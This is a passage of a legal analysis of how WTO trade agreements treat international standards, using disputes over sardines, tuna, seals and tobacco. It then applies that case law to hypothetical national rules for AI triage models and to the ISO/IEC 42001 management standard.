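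Norway's lawyer would probably win this argument. Article 2.4 introduces its examples with the words "for instance", so other reasons can also count. In the sardines case, the Appellate Body compared the exception with a rule in the WTO's food safety agreement that allows a member to go beyond a standard that is too weak for the protection it seeks. Brazil would then have to prove that a limit of 90 milligrams achieves Norway's aim, which is difficult if Norway wants less lead than that. Norway would still have to use the parts of the standard that do suit its aim, such as the laboratory method, and Brazil could still argue under Article 2.2 that a limit of 40 milligrams restricts trade more than necessary.

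Developing countries have more freedom under Article 12.4. It recognises that they may adopt regulations and standards meant to preserve local technology and production methods, and that they should not be expected to use international standards that are "not appropriate to their development, financial and trade needs". This includes test methods, which can matter more than the limits a standard sets if the country has no laboratory able to run the test. The wording is weak and its value in a dispute is uncertain, but it gives a poorer country a reasonable answer if a richer one asks why it did not use an ISO standard. Under Article 12.8, the TBT Committee, made up of all WTO members, can also grant a developing country a temporary exception from the agreement's obligations.

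### Which standards count as international

In *US–Tuna II*, a long dispute with the United States, Mexico raised the question of who can write an international standard. Tuna in the eastern tropical Pacific often swim beneath dolphins, so the Mexican fleet caught tuna by chasing and netting dolphins, then releasing them. American rules denied the label "dolphin-safe" to tuna caught this way, even if every dolphin survived, because the United States believed that the chase itself harmed dolphins. Under an international agreement on dolphin conservation, the AIDCP, tuna counted as dolphin-safe if the crew killed or seriously injured no dolphins while catching it. Mexico argued that Article 2.4 obliged the United States to use the AIDCP's definition.

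The panel accepted the definition as an international standard, but found that Mexico had not shown that the definition could achieve the American aims at the level of protection the United States had chosen. In May 2012 the Appellate Body held instead that the AIDCP definition was not an international standard. The treaty defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A country could join the AIDCP only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite it. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but could not show that any country that asked would automatically be invited.

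So Mexico lost its claim about standards. The United States lost on discrimination instead, as it had in the meat case. It had to revise its labelling rules twice before the WTO accepted them in January 2019, more than ten years after Mexico's complaint. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the conditions for the label were a technical regulation, although American shops could lawfully sell tuna without the label. A rule can therefore be mandatory in the treaty's sense even if it only controls a claim sellers make, such as "dolphin-safe", and does not ban the product.

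To decide what "open" meant, the judges used a decision that the TBT Committee adopted by consensus in 2000. It contains six principles for bodies that write international standards. Locks summarises these principles for members' officials roughly as follows.

| Principle | What the standards body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Make its work programme and proposals accessible, and leave enough time for comments |
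| Openness | Let all WTO members take part at every level of standard-setting |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no member, region or supplier, and use consensus procedures |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulation, markets and science in different countries, avoid harming competition or innovation, and base standards on performance |
| Coherence | Cooperate with other international bodies so as not to duplicate their work |
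| Development dimension | Help developing countries to participate, and allow for their constraints |

Ten years earlier, the sardines panel had treated the principles as a policy statement that did not control the meaning of the treaty. The Appellate Body now treated the decision containing them as a later agreement among WTO members on how to interpret the treaty, which gave the principles legal weight. They require a standards body to be open at every stage of writing a standard, and a body that follows them will find it easier to show that WTO members recognise its work.

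A commentator on a trade-law blog noted that the ruling in *Tuna* (2012) lets an organisation qualify as an international standardising body even if it has produced only one standard and mostly does something else. The commentator also noted that the judges looked more closely at the quality of the process before giving a standard its "offensive and defensive" effects, meaning that exporters can use it to attack a regulation and governments can use it to defend one.

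The two rulings are in some tension over consensus. The sardines ruling held that the treaty's definition of a standard does not require consensus, but the tuna ruling gave legal weight to a set of principles that includes it. The judges in the tuna case did not need to resolve this because the AIDCP failed the test of openness. A standard that a committee passed by majority vote, over strong objections from several countries, could still be disputed.

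ISO and IEC would probably pass the general test for an international body. The negotiators took many of the treaty's definitions from an ISO/IEC guide and told national standards bodies to report to the ISO/IEC Information Centre in Geneva, which suggests they considered both organisations international. But the agreement has no exclusive list of such bodies, unlike the food safety agreement, which names Codex. This leaves room for newer organisations and for the engineers' association IEEE, whose status Cihon thought was untested. Each standard therefore has to qualify on its own facts. It must also deal with products or related processes, and whether AI management standards do so is a separate question.

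### The shield for governments that follow a standard

The second sentence of Article 2.5 contains the trade-law presumption. In a dispute under Article 2.2 without that presumption, Brazil would have to show that Norway's limit restricts trade more than its aim requires. The panel would look at how much the limit helps protect children, how much trade it prevents and how bad the consequences would be if the protection failed. Brazil would usually also propose an alternative, such as a warning label, and argue that it would protect children equally well with less harm to trade. If Brazil's evidence established an initial case, Norway would have to answer it.

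Brazil had the burden of proof anyway, and with the presumption it needs stronger evidence. The presumption therefore adds to an advantage that Norway already had. It should help Norway most in close cases, where the evidence on both sides is thin.

The presumption is also limited to objectives listed in Article 2.2, because Article 2.5 covers only those "explicitly mentioned" there. The aims in the sardines case included fair competition, which is a legitimate objective under Article 2.4 but is not on the list. A government that followed an international standard exactly, but only to promote fair competition, would get no presumption. The same problem could arise for AI laws that aim at fairness or privacy.

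A regulation must also match a standard more closely to be "in accordance with" it than to use it "as a basis for" the rules. Norway could base its regulation on the ISO standard, add a few requirements of its own and satisfy Article 2.4, but still not qualify for the presumption. And the presumption concerns only unnecessary obstacles to trade. It doesn't protect a government that treats foreign products worse than domestic ones, and the United States lost its disputes over both meat and tuna because of such discrimination.

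Australia tried to use this protection to defend its tobacco law. Since December 2012 it has required cigarettes to be sold in drab brown packs with no logos and the brand name in a standard typeface. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia challenged the law at the WTO. Australia replied that the law protected health, one of the listed objectives, and followed guidelines under the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Those guidelines recommend that governments consider plain packaging, and most WTO members belong to the convention.

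In June 2018 the WTO panel on Australia's tobacco plain packaging law decided that the guidelines under the WHO's tobacco control convention were not a standard for plain packaging under the TBT Agreement. The agreement defines a standard as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", and Australia had not shown that the guidelines did this for plain packs. A recommendation does not meet this definition just because nearly every health ministry in the world supports it. Without a relevant standard, Australia could not rely on the agreement's presumption that a measure in accordance with international standards does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

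Australia won even without the presumption. The panel found that plain packs, together with larger health warnings and Australia's other tobacco measures, helped to reduce smoking. The complainants suggested alternatives, including higher taxes and a minimum purchase age of 21, but did not persuade the panel that any of them made the law unnecessary. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost in June 2020. A government with similarly good public health evidence probably does not need an ISO standard to defend its law at the WTO, though a standard would be more useful to a government with weak evidence.

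### Paperwork for rules that depart

Article 2.9 applies when a proposed regulation may significantly affect other members' trade and no relevant international standard exists or the regulation's technical content does not accord with one. The government must then publish an early notice of its plans and notify other members through the WTO Secretariat, naming the products concerned and briefly giving its reasons. On request, it must supply the draft and, where possible, point out the parts that deviate in substance from the international standard. It must also leave reasonable time for written comments, discuss them if asked and take them into account.

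Article 2.10 allows a government to skip these steps when an urgent safety, health, environmental or national security problem arises. It must then notify other WTO members as soon as it adopts the regulation, explain the urgency and accept comments afterwards.

A regulation in accordance with an international standard does not trigger the notification requirement in Article 2.9, so following ISO saves a ministry some work and delay. This incentive seems weak, because other governments can criticise a notified draft but cannot veto it. The regulator can read their comments, disagree and go ahead. Members submitted 3,337 notifications in 2019, up from about 3,000 the year before, according to *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0*, which treats the system as a success because it brings out problems while a draft is still easy to change. Governments that notify this often do not seem much deterred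 by the process, and few ministries probably choose a standard mainly to avoid it.

The requirement has more effect by informing other governments. For example, Brazil's officials learn of Norway's proposed limit of 40 milligrams before it becomes law and can ask, in front of every other member, why a limit of 90 milligrams was not good enough.

### Rules for auditors and for standards bodies

Article 2.4 covers the content of regulations, and Article 5.4 sets a parallel duty for conformity assessment. When a government requires positive proof that products meet a regulation or standard, its central bodies must base their procedures on relevant guides or recommendations from international standards bodies. For example, if Norway required a laboratory to test every shipment of toys, it should start from the international guidance on how laboratories work.

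The exception is worded differently from the one in Article 2.4. A government may depart from the guidance if it is inappropriate for that country and the government explains why when asked. Possible reasons include national security, health, safety, the environment and preventing deceptive practices. The text refers to "guides or recommendations" rather than "standards" because of its age. In the early 1990s, ISO and IEC published their rules for certification bodies as guides. They later turned these into standards such as ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit management systems today.

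Article 5 has no equivalent of the trade-law presumption. A government that copies the international rules for auditors meets its duty and avoids the notification requirement in Article 5.6, but this does not protect it from the claim that its procedure is stricter than necessary. Article 6 gives accreditation some support. A country deciding whether to trust another's test results or certificates must take into account, as a sign of competence, that the foreign body has proved its compliance with international guidance, for instance through accreditation.

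Annex 3, the Code of Good Practice, sets separate rules for national standards bodies. Paragraph F requires a body that develops a standard to use the relevant international standard as a basis, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, "for instance, because of an insufficient level of protection". Article 2.4 does not contain that phrase. If Norway's standards body thinks ISO's lead limit is too high for small children, it can publish a voluntary standard with a lower limit and cite the phrase as its justification.

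The duty applies only when a body decides to write a standard. Before adopting it, the body must normally allow at least 60 days for comments and, as far as practicable, announce whether the draft deviates from international standards. If a standards body from another country comments and asks for a reply, the reply must explain why any deviation is necessary.

Under Article 4, a government must ensure that standards bodies within its central administration follow the code, but for private bodies it need only take "such reasonable measures as may be available". If a private body's conduct significantly affects another member's trade, that member can start a dispute, but only against the government, since only governments belong to the WTO. The Bureau of Indian Standards, a statutory body, is therefore under a stricter rule than BSI, which is not part of the British government. In either country,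 publishing the ISO text unchanged is the easiest way to satisfy paragraph F of the code.

### Enforcement since December 2019

These duties have always been slow to enforce. Peru's sardine dispute took a little over two years to resolve, which is quick for a WTO case. A government that loses a dispute has to change its rules to comply, but it does not normally pay for the trade it blocked in the meantime.

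A worse problem for enforcement is that the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. It should have seven judges, and three must hear each appeal. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and created obligations that WTO members had never negotiated. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019. The tobacco appeal went ahead because the judges had already heard it, and the report on it was the Appellate Body's last.

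Panels still hear complaints, but a panel's ruling binds the parties only after the WTO's members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic unless a party appeals. The members then can't adopt the ruling until the appeal is over, which never happens because there are no judges to hear it. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. It leaves the loser with no binding ruling to obey and the winner unable to get permission to retaliate.

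In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled on a complaint by Hong Kong against a United States requirement that companies mark goods from Hong Kong as products of China. The panel ruled against the United States, which appealed the next month. The WTO's Appellate Body had no members to hear the appeal, so the ruling had no legal effect.

A losing party doesn't always take this route. In 2024 a panel ruled on Malaysia's complaint, brought partly under the TBT Agreement, about the EU's treatment of biofuel made from palm oil. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report. The EU, China, Brazil, Canada, Australia, Norway and others have also agreed, under an arrangement dating from April 2020, to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. Japan and Britain joined later, but the United States and India have not.

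Whether a government can enforce the duty to use international standards therefore depends on which country it is complaining about. Norway and Brazil both belong to the arbitration arrangement, so if Brazil won a case against Norway over the 40-milligram limit, Norway could appeal to the arbitrators but would have to accept their decision. If the United States set the same limit, Brazil could win before a panel and get nothing, because the United States could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case this way, but few countries have a market large enough to make such a threat effective.

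The stoppage also leaves unsettled whether an international standard needs consensus, how far a regulation can go beyond a standard before contradicting it, and how much evidence it takes to defeat the trade-law presumption. Panels can rule on these questions, but they may disagree, and there is no court above them to resolve the disagreement.

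## Whether the WTO rules cover AI management standards

No WTO panel has yet ruled on a regulation about AI, so lawyers have to work out from older cases about fish, meat and cigarettes whether the duty to use international standards and the trade-law presumption extend to ISO/IEC 42001. The Codex standard in the sardines case covered the contents of a tin and the name on its label, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work.

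A manufacturer might sell hospitals a triage terminal for the emergency desk. The terminal measures a patient's pulse, records their symptoms, and runs a built-in AI model to decide whether the patient is urgent. The manufacturer might also sell the same model as a cloud service. Nurses would then type the same information into a web page, and the model would run on servers in the manufacturer's country.

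Country A allows triage models only if they miss no more than 5% of urgent patients in an official test. Country B sets no limit but requires the manufacturer to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The manufacturer's government wants to challenge both rules. Its chances of success depend on whether the model counts as a good, whether ISO/IEC 42001 concerns products, whether the standard is relevant to each country's aim, and whether the treaty gives that aim extra protection.

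### Is AI a good or a service?

The TBT Agreement covers only goods, and a note to its definitions excludes services. Services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which also took effect in 1995.

The terminal is a good. In a 1997 dispute over Canada's treatment of foreign magazines, the Appellate Body counted a magazine as a good even though people pay for its articles and advertising space, which look more like services. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) likewise finds it uncontroversial that the rules on goods apply to AI inside a physical product, such as an automated vehicle.

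The cloud version looks like a service, since only data crosses the border. Sekine classifies AI that supplies information or ideas on its own as a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, argues that classifying generative AI generally as goods is "legally and strategically untenable". WTO judges have also applied the GATS to technology its negotiators barely knew. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered distribution over the internet.

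The best evidence that the TBT Agreement covers AI outside physical products is what regulators do. Medical device laws commonly treat software as a device, wherever it runs, and governments report such laws to the TBT Committee. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) estimates that WTO members had notified around 500 measures on digital products by July 2024, including rules for AI and for software as a medical device. The EU notified its draft AI Act in 2021, and the draft covered AI systems whether or not they were part of a physical product. It would also be odd if the same model, making the same mistakes with the same patients, fell under different rules because of where the computer is.

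But a government loses little by notifying a measure that the agreement might not cover, so these notifications are weak evidence of what the law is. According to Sekine, the EU itself has sided with countries that want the GATS to apply to a service even when customers could also get it in tangible form. WTO members have never agreed on whether the GATS applies in such cases.

A law that covers both versions may fall under both treaties. Ko (고) (2026) draws this point from the magazine case in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, a study of the EU AI Act by a South Korean trade official, and sees a practical problem. If the TBT Agreement covers only the physical part of a product, a government could notify the rules for that part but not the rules for the attached service. Other governments would then see only some of the law's effect on trade.

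### What changes if it is a service

The GATS gives international standards much less weight than the TBT Agreement does.

| | TBT Agreement | GATS Article VI:5 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Regulations on goods | Regulations on services, in sectors the government has promised to open |
| Duty to start from an international standard | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Benefit of following a standard | The trade-law presumption, if its conditions are met | A panel takes the standard into account |
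| Risk in ignoring a standard | A breach of Article 2.4 | None under this rule |

The negotiators meant to write fuller rules later. Article VI:4 tells a WTO council to develop them so that licensing rules and technical standards are "not more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service", as quoted in Roy's *Services Domestic Regulation*. In three decades, the council has agreed on such rules only for accountants, and those have never taken effect. A group of members has since made a separate deal on the regulation of services. One of its commitments, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*, is that governments should develop technical standards through open and transparent processes. That commitment concerns how governments make standards, and not all WTO members support the deal.

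In the meantime, Article VI:5 applies. Article VI:5(b) requires a panel judging a government's rule to take account of the standards of relevant international organisations "applied by that Member". A government that applies ISO/IEC 42001 to cloud services can therefore cite the standard in its defence, but nobody can use Article VI:5(b) to complain that a government does not apply it.

A complaint about Country A's limit would also depend on whether Country A had promised to open the sector. Many governments made such commitments on data processing in the 1990s, but fewer did on medical services. Under the United Nations classification that most of them used, the more specific description applies, so software that sorts emergency patients probably belongs under health. If Country A made a commitment on health services, the manufacturer's government would still have to show that the limit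 is more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality (or fails one of the treaty's other criteria) and that it undermines the commitment. It would also have to show that nobody could reasonably have expected such a rule when Country A made the commitment, which for many countries was in 1994. Country A would answer that everyone expects governments to regulate the safety of medicine. This seems stronger than the possible reply that nobody in 1994 expected a test for triage software.

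WTO members never formally agreed what "technical standards" means in Article VI of the GATS. The definition that negotiators worked with, which Sekine applies to the AI Act, includes rules on "the manner in which [the service] is supplied". A requirement to manage AI in a certain way easily fits that wording. Organisational standards therefore fit best under the GATS, although it is the treaty that does the least to promote international standards.

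### Does a management standard concern products?

The TBT Agreement applies to the terminal, but it covers only certain kinds of document. A technical regulation must lay down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". An international standard must also deal with products or related processes and production methods, but this is a separate test. Country A's limit could therefore be a technical regulation even if ISO/IEC 42001 were not a standard in the treaty's sense, in which case Country A would have no duty to use it.

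Country A's limit on the miss rate easily qualifies as a rule about product characteristics. In a case about France's ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body gave hardness, tensile strength and flammability as examples of such characteristics. Like these, a miss rate is a property that a laboratory can measure in the product.

It is less clear that the rules cover Country B's certificate, because of *EC–Seal Products*. In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal fur, oil and other seal products, but made exceptions for products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and from small hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained. The panel treated the measure as a technical regulation because it thought the exceptions laid down characteristics of the products. In 2014 the Appellate Body reversed this, finding that who hunted the seal and why were not characteristics of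 the products.

The Appellate Body left open whether such rules might instead concern "related" processes and production methods. It said that a process must have a "sufficient nexus" with a product's characteristics to count as related, but did not decide whether the seal hunts had one. Mexico proposed the word "their" in the treaty's phrase late in the negotiations to keep out methods unrelated to a product's characteristics, such as the wages a factory pays.

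On this reasoning, the manufacturer's government could argue that a certificate describes the company, as the exceptions in the seal case described the hunters. The certificate must state that it does not cover products. A company can earn one even if its triage model misses 20% of urgent patients, and the same certificate can apply to a chatbot, an accounting tool and the terminal.

Lawyers had much the same argument in the 1990s about whether the TBT Agreement covered ISO's older management standards. ISO 9001 was easier to link to products, because it exists to help a factory supply goods that consistently meet customers' and legal requirements. ISO 14001 was harder, because a factory that manages its waste water better may still make exactly the same chairs. Developing countries also feared that importers would use certificates to keep out their goods, and ISO wrote into ISO 14001 that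 it did not intend the standard to create trade barriers. No WTO dispute has settled whether the agreement covers either standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 falls between the two. Some of its controls, such as those on the quality of training data and on testing before release, affect what a model does. An AI model gets its behaviour from its data and training, so the link between process and product is arguably closer than for most manufactured goods. Other requirements, such as deciding whether climate change is a relevant issue, have no obvious connection with whether a terminal misses a heart attack. A panel could find the nexus for some clauses and not for others. Article 2.4 allows for this by referring to standards "or the relevant parts of them".

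Two developments favour a wide reading. In 2024 the panel in Malaysia's palm oil case, which neither side appealed, accepted that rules on which biofuels count as renewable were technical regulations, although nobody can see renewability in the fuel itself. Ko also treats the AI Act as a technical regulation, pointing to its duties to run a risk management system, govern data and write technical documents. If these duties qualify, Country B's certificate probably does too. But Ko does not apply the nexus test from the seal case to them, and a challenge would start there. Sekine notes that the Act does not centre on a fixed threshold of protection and lets companies design their own risk management, so there is a real question whether the EU's Act qualifies.

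Country B might be content to lose this argument. If its rule is not a technical regulation, the rule cannot get the trade-law presumption, but it would not need it either, because Article 2.2's ban on unnecessary obstacles to trade would not apply. The rule would still have to comply with the older rules on trade in goods, mainly those against discrimination.

### Is the standard relevant to a tested limit?

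If a panel accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard under the TBT Agreement, the manufacturer's government could accuse Country A of ignoring it. But Article 2.4 requires governments to use an international standard only if it is "relevant", which the sardines panel took to mean that it bears upon or relates to the matter in hand. The Codex standard was relevant because it covered the same fish as the EU's regulation.

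ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that uses AI and has no provisions specific to triage. Country A could argue that a standard on how companies should be organised does not bear on how many patients a device may miss. The manufacturer's government would reply that the standard requires companies to assess risks to individuals, set criteria and test their systems, and that Annex B mentions acceptable error rates. Both the regulation and the standard are meant to limit harm from AI. This argument is plausible, and a panel that took a broad view of relevance might accept it.

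This would not be enough for the manufacturer's government, which would also have to prove that ISO/IEC 42001 is an effective and appropriate way to ensure that devices miss no more than 5% of urgent patients. The sardines panel explained that a standard is ineffective if it cannot accomplish the aim and inappropriate if it is not specially suitable for it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on missed urgent patients, so a company can follow it perfectly and set its own limit at 25%. Country A could make this point from the text of the standard alone, as the United States did with the Codex rule on origin.

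Country A will find it harder to argue that a management standard would not achieve its aim if that aim is vague. It is plausible that such a standard would deliver "responsible AI", but not that it would prevent deaths among urgent patients whom software wrongly sends to the back of the queue. Article 2.4 therefore gives a regulator a reason to state its aim precisely, which is easy to do.

Country A's test method is more open to challenge. If Country A invented its own way of counting misses, the manufacturer's government could ask why it had not started from ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers measuring how well such models perform. The treaty would therefore push Country A towards a common way of measuring but let it choose its own threshold.

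Article 2.8 of the WTO agreement also favours Country A. It tells governments to write technical regulations, wherever appropriate, in terms of "performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". For example, a government that wants fire doors to hold back flames for an hour should require that and let manufacturers choose between steel and treated wood. Country A's limit for triage models is a performance requirement, so a small company with an unusual way of working can sell there if its model passes. Country B prescribes a way of working and does not check the result.

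The management standard would be the better choice in some cases, and the legal pressure to use it is strongest when regulators know least about the harm. For a general chatbot that gives health advice, Country A might have no trusted test and no agreed way to count mistakes. It would then struggle to show that ISO/IEC 42001 was inappropriate merely because the standard lacks a number that Country A cannot supply either.

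### Which aims earn the presumption?

Both countries want to protect patients, and Article 2.2 names human health. Country A cannot claim the presumption, because its limit is not in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001 or any other international standard. Country B might gain it, but would have to prove that it meets every condition. Da Fonseca Azevedo explains that the tobacco panel put this burden on the government claiming the presumption.

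Article 2.2 does not name equality, privacy or fundamental rights, so a rule with only those aims cannot qualify for the presumption. If Country B also required the certificate for software that ranks job applicants, solely to prevent racial discrimination, the presumption would not apply. A government could sometimes describe a rights problem as a health problem. For example, a triage model that misses urgent patients more often when they have dark skin endangers their health as well as discriminating against them. It is hard to make the same argument about a rejected job application.

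The AI Act has mixed aims. Its first article lists health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The EU's notification to the WTO gave the aims as preventing deceptive practices and protecting consumers, protecting human health or safety, quality requirements, and harmonisation. On that basis, da Fonseca Azevedo thinks the Act could initially qualify for the presumption, depending on how the EU uses standards. That seems optimistic, because quality and harmonisation are not on the list in Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, and the notification's headings leave out fundamental rights, which are among the Act's main purposes.

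The treaty's wording allows both views, and no panel has had to choose between them. Article 2.5 covers a regulation adopted "for one of the legitimate objectives explicitly mentioned", and the EU could argue that one such objective is enough. A complainant could answer that each requirement needs its own justification, and that a rule against emotion recognition in offices, for example, has little to do with health.

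Governments can more easily justify a rule on fundamental rights grounds when the AI is supplied through the cloud. Article XIV of the GATS lets a government justify a rule that would otherwise break its commitments, for reasons that include public morals, public order, health, privacy and safety. Sekine argues that public morals can cover fundamental rights. But the government has to prove this defence, and following ISO standards does not count in its favour.

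### Rules for the certificate itself

Country B requires the manufacturer to manage its AI according to ISO/IEC 42001 and to have an independent auditor confirm that it does. The standard itself does not require the independent audit.

Conformity assessment gets no trade-law presumption, so Country B could have the presumption for requiring companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still have to defend requiring a certificate. Exporters probably mind the certificate most, since it means auditors' fees and a visit every year.

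Under Article 5.4, governments are to start from international guidance, which for Country B means ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. If Country B let only its own ministry's inspectors audit the company, using their own method, the manufacturer's government would have a good complaint. That government could not use Article 5.4 to argue that Country A should ask for a certificate instead of a test, because the article covers how to check a requirement, not what the requirement should be.

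ISO 9001 came into European product law by a similar route. From the 1990s, EU rules on many products let manufacturers show that their goods met legal safety requirements partly through an approved quality system, which companies usually built on ISO 9001. The law set the safety requirements, and the quality system was evidence that each item produced would meet them. ISO/IEC 42001 could serve the same purpose in Country A, where an audited management system could give the regulator evidence that the model on sale in November is still the one it tested in March.

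Article 5.1.2 sets the general limit, which is that a procedure must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that products conform, taking account of the risks if they do not. Ko concludes from a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over railway equipment that no check removes all risk, and that a government may check more strictly where a failure would do more harm. Ko adds that a manufacturer's own declaration may be a less restrictive alternative to an outside inspection if it gives as much confidence. Country B could probably justify an outside audit for a device that decides who sees a doctor first.

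Country A has to meet the same requirement, and its choice of test could breach it. Suppose it tries each device on 59 urgent patients and allows no misses. A device with a true miss rate of 5% would pass only about 5% of the time (0.95^59), but a good device that misses 2% would fail about 70% of the time (1 − 0.98^59). If Country A used 500 urgent patients and allowed 16 misses, the first device would still pass less than 5% of the time, and the good device would pass about 97% of the time. An exporter could fairly call the small test stricter than necessary. Country A would reply that records for 500 patients are expensive to collect, and the panel would have to weigh that expense against the small test's rejection of good devices.

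Software updates complicate conformity assessment further. Article 5.2.7 of the TBT Agreement limits the reassessment of a modified product to what is necessary to decide whether it still conforms. Ko sees a dilemma for the AI Act, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If regulators read that phrase narrowly, a model could gradually diverge from the one they approved. If they read it to include minor updates, the procedure could become stricter than Article 5.1.2 allows. Ko also suggests that a conflict would arise under Article 5.4 if the EU found ISO and IEC standards too weak on fundamental rights and imposed its own "common specifications", technical rules that the European Commission can adopt itself. This argument is less convincing because such specifications would mostly set out what an AI system has to achieve, and the natural objection would come under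 Article 2.4.

### Which rule is easier to defend?

Country B's rule looks easier to defend than Country A's because it follows an ISO standard for a health aim and may therefore get a presumption in its favour. Country B also avoids notification under Article 2.9 for the parts of its rule that accord with the standard. But its defence depends on several doubtful points, above all that a standard about organisations concerns products. If the presumption failed, Country B would have to show how much a certificate contributes to patients' safety, and it would have no figure to offer. The manufacturer's government could even argue that Country A's limit is the better alternative, because one test of the device protects patients more directly than years of audits.

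Country A has no presumption in its favor, and it has to notify its rule if the effect on trade may be significant. But it has the better case on the merits, because it can state how many patients its limit protects. In a hospital with 5,000 urgent patients a year, a device at the limit would miss 250, while a certified device with a 20% miss rate would miss 1,000. If the manufacturer's government proposed a certificate as a less restrictive alternative, it would have to show that a certificate protects patients equally well, which it could not do.

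The bigger legal risk for Country A is a discrimination claim, the ground on which the United States lost disputes over both meat and tuna. If Country A tests every device on records from its own hospitals, a model trained abroad may do worse because patients' ages and illnesses, or the way nurses write notes, differ between countries. Most of the devices that fail would then be foreign. Under the Appellate Body's rulings since 2012, a rule is allowed to disadvantage imports if the whole difference comes from a legitimate regulatory distinction. Country A has a good argument that its test meets this condition, because a device that does badly on its patients' records is dangerous to them. The argument would be weaker if domestic manufacturers had trained their models on the same records, or if Country A exempted software developed by its public hospitals.

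The law does little to discourage the stricter rule. Country A can reduce its legal risk further by asking for a management system that follows ISO/IEC 42001 and adding the 5% limit on top. The limit is compatible with the standard, under which companies are expected to meet their legal obligations. The obstacles for Country A are mostly practical. It needs statisticians, patient records and officials who can defend the limit at the WTO, while Country B only has to cite a standard. A small health ministry may well choose the certificate for that reason, which would apply even if the WTO did not exist.

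Either country could avoid most of these requirements by applying the standard only to its own purchases. Article 1.4 of the TBT Agreement excludes purchasing specifications that public bodies set for their own needs. If Country B's public hospitals bought terminals only from certified companies, the TBT Agreement would not apply, and the specification would be subject to trade rules only if Country B had joined the WTO's separate procurement agreement.

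### What scholars say about the EU AI Act

Most published work on AI and WTO law is about the AI Act, and its conclusions differ. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and the manipulation of vulnerable groups. It finds "potential for conflict" with both agreements, because the bans may restrict access to the EU market and treat similar AI products differently. *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*, a Chinese article on the Act's legality under the GATS, also concludes that the bans may conflict with some GATS provisions. Sekine, however, concludes that the Act can be consistent with WTO law.

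Soprana and Sekine both find that the Act may breach the EU's GATS commitments on market access, but Sekine concludes that the exceptions in Article XIV justify it. The hard part of this defence is showing that each restriction is "necessary". A panel would weigh the importance of the interest the rule protects, how much the rule contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, and then ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

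The analysis also depends on which part of the Act is at issue. In 2005 the Appellate Body held that an American ban on online gambling amounted to a quota of zero, which broke a market access commitment. The Act's outright bans resemble the gambling ban. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, look more like ordinary quality regulation, because any supplier that meets them can enter the market. The GATS restricts such regulation less. Country A's limit is a requirement of this kind, so the doubts about the bans do not apply to it.

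Scholars disagree more fundamentally about whether to treat AI as a good or a service. Ko analyses the Act as a product law under the TBT Agreement and worries about the parts that the agreement does not cover. The *Journal of World Trade* article starts from services. Soprana's doctoral thesis holds that an AI policy comes under the GATS to the extent that it affects trade in services, which leaves room for the rules on goods to apply too. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that the division between goods and services is inadequate because AI spans both. If most AI is treated as a service, the duty to use international standards will apply only to AI inside physical products, and the trade-law argument for ISO/IEC 42001 will cover much less AI.

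The writers also differ on what to do. Ko wants a "paradigm shift" in rules that negotiators designed for fixed, physical goods, and Sekine would prefer new rules to relying heavily on exceptions from 1994. Da Fonseca Azevedo would first find out how much the existing agreement can do, partly because WTO members work by consensus and show little will to negotiate. Da Fonseca Azevedo also doubts how tightly AI standards can bind anyone, because many read like guidelines and leave countries a lot of discretion. It may therefore be hard to say when a national law is "in accordance with" one.

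## Trade pressure through committees and trade agreements

Most complaints about foreign product rules never become WTO disputes. Suppose Country A announces its 5% limit for triage models. The manufacturer's government dislikes the plan but does not want to spend years on a case that Country A could leave unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it. The government can instead complain in the TBT Committee, which normally meets three times a year in Geneva, or use a trade agreement between the two countries. Either route can lead Country A to change the rule without a ruling on whether it was legal.

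### From a notice to a complaint

Country A first notifies the WTO of its draft, as a treaty requires in many cases, and the WTO passes the notice on to other members. *TBT notifications*, a web page run by Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists such notices with links to the full drafts. Readers have 40 days to comment.

If comments do not help, the manufacturer's government can raise a specific trade concern, which puts the draft on the Committee's agenda. The government explains its objection, others may support it, and Country A replies. The Committee does not vote or rule on who is right, but the complainant can keep raising the concern at later meetings. A WTO (2023) list for a meeting that June shows who had raised and supported each concern and how often it had come up. Kenya, the United States, Costa Rica, India and Colombia had all raised the EU's limits on pesticide residues. A regulator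 who has to answer five governments at every meeting has some reason to look for a compromise.

In her foreword to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala argues that the organisation's role as a forum for discussion is particularly relevant to AI because the technology changes so fast.

### How well the process works

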